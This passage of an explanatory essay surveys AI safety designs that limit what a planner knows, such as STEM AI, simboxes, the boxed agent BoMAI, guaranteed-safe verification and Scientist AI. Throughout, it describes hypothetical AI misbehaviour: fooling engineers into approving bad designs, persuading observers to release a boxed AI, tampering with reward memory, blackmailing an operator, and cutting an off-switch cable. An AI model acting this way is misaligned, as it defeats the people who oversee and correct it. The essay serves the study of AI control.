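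Their main argument concerns checking an AI's work. They imagine a very capable system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers first try it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system has no model of people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. If it has one, the designs may look good because the system has learned what engineers approve of.

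Suppose, hypothetically, that half of a system's designs are good and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system has no model of the engineers, they might approve only 10% of the bad designs, so 90% of the approved designs would be good. If the system has learned what convinces them, they might approve 80% of the bad designs, and only 53% of the approved designs would be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student has learned.

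Leaving people out of the model doesn't completely remove the problem. If engineers reject suspicious designs and modify the system until one passes, they also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because the engineers apply it only when they change the system, whereas a system that models people can apply it every time it produces a design.

They also list reasons why the restriction may be impractical. A transit network is for people, so even the description of the task contains information about them. Puzzles contain information about the people who wrote them. Without a model of people, the system can't work out what a vague request means, so somebody has to state the task completely, and attempts to do this usually leave out things people care about.

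A system can also learn about its supervisors from close supervision, because people who comment on its reasoning as well as its answers reveal something about themselves. A developer may therefore have to choose between supervising an AI closely and limiting what it knows about its supervisors.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive. They think developers should decide early whether an AI will model people, because one that does so at all should do it very well. They expected that an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual world would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Since then, developers have mostly trained AIs on human text and video.

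### An AI that learns only science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a related design called STEM AI. Engineers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use tools to inspect its internal workings and check that its reasoning covers nothing else.

The design depends heavily on that check. Hubinger expects that the best possible STEM AIs, if nothing stopped them, would pursue resources or power in ways that conflict with people. A model restricted to permitted subjects could also create another model that isn't. For example, it might answer a question about learning algorithms by designing a program that learns from any data it receives, including data about people.

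Hubinger therefore suggests that engineers also try to prevent the model from containing any optimisation process of its own, or ensure that any such process ignores the later consequences of its answers. He hopes this will be easier in a model that leaves out people, because modelling agents may make a model more like an agent itself.

He judges competitiveness by whether a leading team could train the system without losing its lead, and whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. The first depends on how well machine learning works in science compared with other fields. He calls the second perhaps one of the biggest sticking points, since confinement to science could massively limit what the system is good for. But he adds that cures for major illnesses or advances in nanotechnology could be worth more than anything other kinds of advanced AI would produce.

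It is still unclear how much scientific ability a model would lose by training only on science. Filtering experiments removed some biology text from the training data without harming performance in other subjects, but a developer of STEM AI would have to remove nearly all ordinary text.

STEM AI also couldn't help make later AI systems safe for people, because that would require thinking about people. Hubinger notes that every other proposal on his list could help with this. STEM AI might even increase the danger if its discoveries made advanced AI easier to build. He suggests directing it towards problems such as simulating a whole human brain, but is unsure whether this would be possible or useful.

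### Simulated worlds with no information about ours

A planner's world model could contain a lot of information about minds but none about the people who built the planner. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered developing AI in a virtual world from which nothing could leak out. People would study its behaviour there before deciding whether to give it access to the real world.

Chalmers concluded that completely isolating an AI is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI must affect people to be useful, and it affects them as soon as they look at what it is doing. If it understood its observers well enough, it could show them whatever would persuade them to let it out.

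He therefore argued that information must not leak in either. Observers should not talk to the AI or give it human texts, from which it could learn their psychology. The AI could also run separately from the simulated physics, as in many video games, so that it wouldn't find its own "brain" by examining its body.

The virtual world would still contain hints about its designers, such as oddities in its physical laws. Yudkowsky and titotal's disagreement about the falling apple was partly about how much such hints reveal. Chalmers thought a superintelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to, but isolation might work for a while with less capable systems. He considered isolation almost certainly safer than starting with an AI that has a physical body.

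*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes testing AI designs in isolated simulated worlds, or "simboxes", where agents would grow up, cooperate and compete. The designers would restrict the agents' knowledge so tightly that the agents would probably lack even the concepts needed to suspect that their world is a simulation.

Human judges would score how well each agent treats the others, and could inspect its thoughts as well as its actions. The agents would never receive the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. In one final test, an agent that has won control of its world would have to choose between keeping its power at the expense of all the others and giving up its own life to bring them back.

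Cannell compares this to the simulations that engineers already use to test cars and nuclear weapons. He expects the main difficulty to be balancing an agent's early drive to gain abilities for itself against concern for others. An agent's scores would probably fluctuate as it developed, so the judges would have to test it many times.

Agents in a simbox would still model other minds, because they would need to understand one another. They could learn a lot about deception and power from their neighbours, and would lack only information about the people outside the simbox.

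That ignorance makes the test more trustworthy, but it also limits what developers can learn about the finished system. An agent that gave up power in a simulated village might act differently in an office, where it could read about AI companies and its own training. A more realistic simulation would reduce this difference but give the agent more clues about the real world. Developers would also have to train the agents without ordinary internet text, which often mentions computers and simulations.

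### A sealed room and a short horizon

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) accept that a capable agent would infer that an outside world exists, and try instead to remove any reason the agent would have to influence it.

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise only the total reward of the current episode. If somebody presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step counts as a reward of 0.

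Suppose an episode has ten steps, and good answers earn 0.8 per step, for a total of 8. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after three steps to do it a favour outside, the agent gets 2.4 and nothing for the other seven steps. If the operator does the favour after the tenth step instead, the episode's rewards are already final. In both cases, nothing that happens outside can raise the agent's score.

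This reasoning protects people only if the agent's world model matches it. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and the agent might suspect that its true reward is whatever number the memory eventually contains. Nobody has tampered with the memory so far, so this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the theory that its reward is what the operator types. An agent that planned with the memory theory might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the memory.

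### How the prior excludes outside influence

BoMAI plans with the single world model to which it assigns the highest probability, so Cohen and colleagues tried to keep the tampering theory from ranking first. They did this through the prior, the weight each world model has before the agent has any evidence.

Each candidate model is a program that runs in two phases. During an episode, it can use only ℓ cells of memory to predict observations and rewards. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory to work out what happened in the rest of the world. The prior multiplies each model's weight by

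β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If β is 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight.

The tampering theory needs extra memory because predicting the episode's rewards requires first predicting what the operator will do outside and how that will change the computer. A model in which rewards depend only on the room can represent the outside world as unchanging until the episode ends.

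Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. They prove that as the designers make β smaller, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often over time.

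The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's behaviour are among the candidates the agent considers. The set of candidates must therefore be so large that no real computer could run the algorithm. The safety proof also assumes that any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. That comparison is very different from one between a room and the world outside it.

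The assumption is plausible, but it might fail for some compact model that nobody has thought of. An accurate model of the operator already has to include what he intends to do after work, so predicting the consequences might take little extra memory. The designers could choose a very small β so that even a small difference in memory matters, but this would presumably slow the agent's learning, since the true model also needs memory and would start with a tiny weight.

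The guarantee also takes hold only eventually, and the agent could do harm before then. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is informal.

### What the boxed agent could still do

BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because operators can keep trying. After discovering a false answer, they can ask the agent for the best arguments against its next proposal, and so become better judges over time.

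They are more concerned about blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They argue that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. This works if the operator remembers it under pressure and doesn't unknowingly carry out part of the threat.

Because BoMAI has no interest in the outside world, it has no incentive to prevent harm there. If the operator asks for a drug that shrinks tumours, BoMAI gains nothing by mentioning that the drug will damage patients' hearts five years later, unless the operator rewards such warnings during the episode. BoMAI also can't do work that requires acting outside the room. It could write a research plan, but it couldn't run a warehouse.

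### A separate model for checking plans

Developers could also leave a planner's knowledge unchanged and check its behaviour against another model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

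They argue that testing alone is not enough for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Whether the world model has to include people depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the possible effects where feasible. Suppose the specification forbids a robot to touch anyone, and the supervisor is standing five metres away. If the model represents her only as able to walk at up to two metres per second in any direction, she could be anywhere within four metres of where she started after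 two seconds. A plan that keeps the robot out of that circle is safe for those two seconds, and the verifier can check this without information about her intentions.

If the specification also forbids the robot to mislead her, the model has to represent what she believes. It may also have to predict how people adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a million safe miles before that change might not show that the cars are safe after it.

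The verifier can't detect what the world model leaves out. Suppose the specification requires that the supervisor can always switch the robot off, and the model includes the switch but not its cable on the floor. The verifier could approve a route on which the robot cuts the cable. Dalrymple and colleagues include completeness in their definition, but somebody still has to show that a particular model is complete. They also acknowledge that terms such as "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally.

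This is easiest for a machine with a narrow job, because its world model has less to cover. Dalrymple has pursued the idea through Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He and his colleagues argue that systems with such guarantees could plausibly compete with systems that lack them.

### A broad model without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed nearly the opposite restriction in 2025. His Scientist AI would have a broad model of the world, including people, but no goals of its own. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of acting. It could therefore estimate how likely a robot's route is to injure the supervisor, which a planner without a model of people could not do.

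Hubinger, discussing a similar idea, questions whether engineers can separate prediction from optimisation so cleanly. A model asked which action would be best for somebody in a given situation probably has to run some kind of search to find the answer. Designers would have to rule out such questions or make sure that answering them is safe.

Users could also add goals back to Scientist AI. A short program could list possible plans, get each one's probability of success from the model, and carry out the one most likely to succeed, much like the one-step planner someone could build from GPT-4's predictions about social media posts. If the world model determines how far a planner can reach, this planner could aim at anything Scientist AI can predict. Somebody would have to control who connects the model to a search procedure and to the means of acting.

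### Learned models that contain more than users know

Restricting a model also requires knowing what it contains. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out that engineers used to write the model and the goal together, so the goal usually covered everything in the model that mattered. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may not know what else the model represents.

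For example, "send as many parcels as possible" is a reasonable goal for the small warehouse model but not for the larger one. A user who didn't know that a learned model included the off switch wouldn't think to add a condition about it.

Users may also misread a model's terms, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". Or they may expect the planner to interpret a goal with common sense, as a person would. Klassen and colleagues expect this to become more common as more untrained people use planners, especially if they can give instructions in ordinary language.

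They also see an advantage in a model that contains more than the goal requires. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil as it drives to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's only goal is to reach the factory, but its model includes the oil and its effects. A suitable planning algorithm can therefore make the truck clean a few cells on the way and leave the animals room to move. Without oil in the model, the planner couldn't deliberately avoid this harm.

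### Ignorance and care

Klassen and colleagues therefore want learned models to include more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires, while Kumar and Garrabrant want models that contain less about people. Some knowledge would satisfy both. A robot that predicts where the supervisor's feet will be can avoid driving over them without knowing what she is thinking.

However, a planner can also use knowledge that helps it avoid obstructing people to obstruct them. The truck's model predicts which cells the beaver can no longer cross. A similar model of a warehouse predicts which stack of parcels would keep the supervisor from reaching the off switch. The score determines whether the planner avoids building that stack or builds it to block her.

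Klassen and colleagues describe several scores that penalise side effects. The simplest counts how many facts about the world a plan changes, whether or not the changes are bad. This score would not reliably protect the switch in the larger warehouse model, because the robot being switched off after it sends the first parcel counts as a change, just as jamming the switch does.

Another score counts how many of other agents' possible goals a plan makes unreachable. Jamming the switch makes the supervisor's goal of stopping the robot unreachable, so this score can favour the plan she would want, which lets her use the switch. But it works only if the planner has information about her and her goals, and a behaviorist genie's builders would be trying to keep most of that information out of its model. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible goals by hand in their examples and suggest that planners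 could learn them from data in real applications.

Leaving people out of the model could still prevent deliberate manipulation, which may be the more serious danger in a very capable system. With an ordinary delivery robot, accidental injuries are probably more common, and they are harder to prevent if the model omits people. Engineers can add physical protections that work whatever the model contains, such as low speeds and a bumper that stops the motors. Comparable protections are harder to build for an assistant that gives medical or financial advice.

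### The cost in usefulness

The more a job depends on the excluded knowledge, the worse a confined system will do it. A program that predicts protein shapes has little use for knowledge of supervisors. A planner that arranges deliveries needs to predict when people will be at home. An assistant that handles complaints has to predict what will satisfy an angry customer, and the knowledge this requires is close to what it would need to manipulate one. Developers could therefore use confined systems for engineering and physics, and rely on other safeguards for sales or management.

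A competitor's unrestricted planner could do the same scientific work as a STEM AI and also negotiate contracts, explain its results to customers and help develop the next system. Confining one company's planner doesn't protect anyone from planners built by others. Chalmers thought limited AI might be useful as a first step, but he expected the arrangement to be unstable because somebody would eventually build systems with broader abilities.

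Competition would matter less if narrow systems were much cheaper or if customers and regulators demanded evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to show that sufficiently risky systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already must. Under such a rule, a planner with a limited model might reach the market sooner than a more capable one, because its developer would have fewer effects to account for.

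Most of these designs also require building the system around the restriction. Engineers can't simply add it to a language-model agent in which one set of weights both predicts events and chooses actions. A company that already has such an agent would need to train a new system, which would probably be weaker, and then make sure nobody connects it to the old model.
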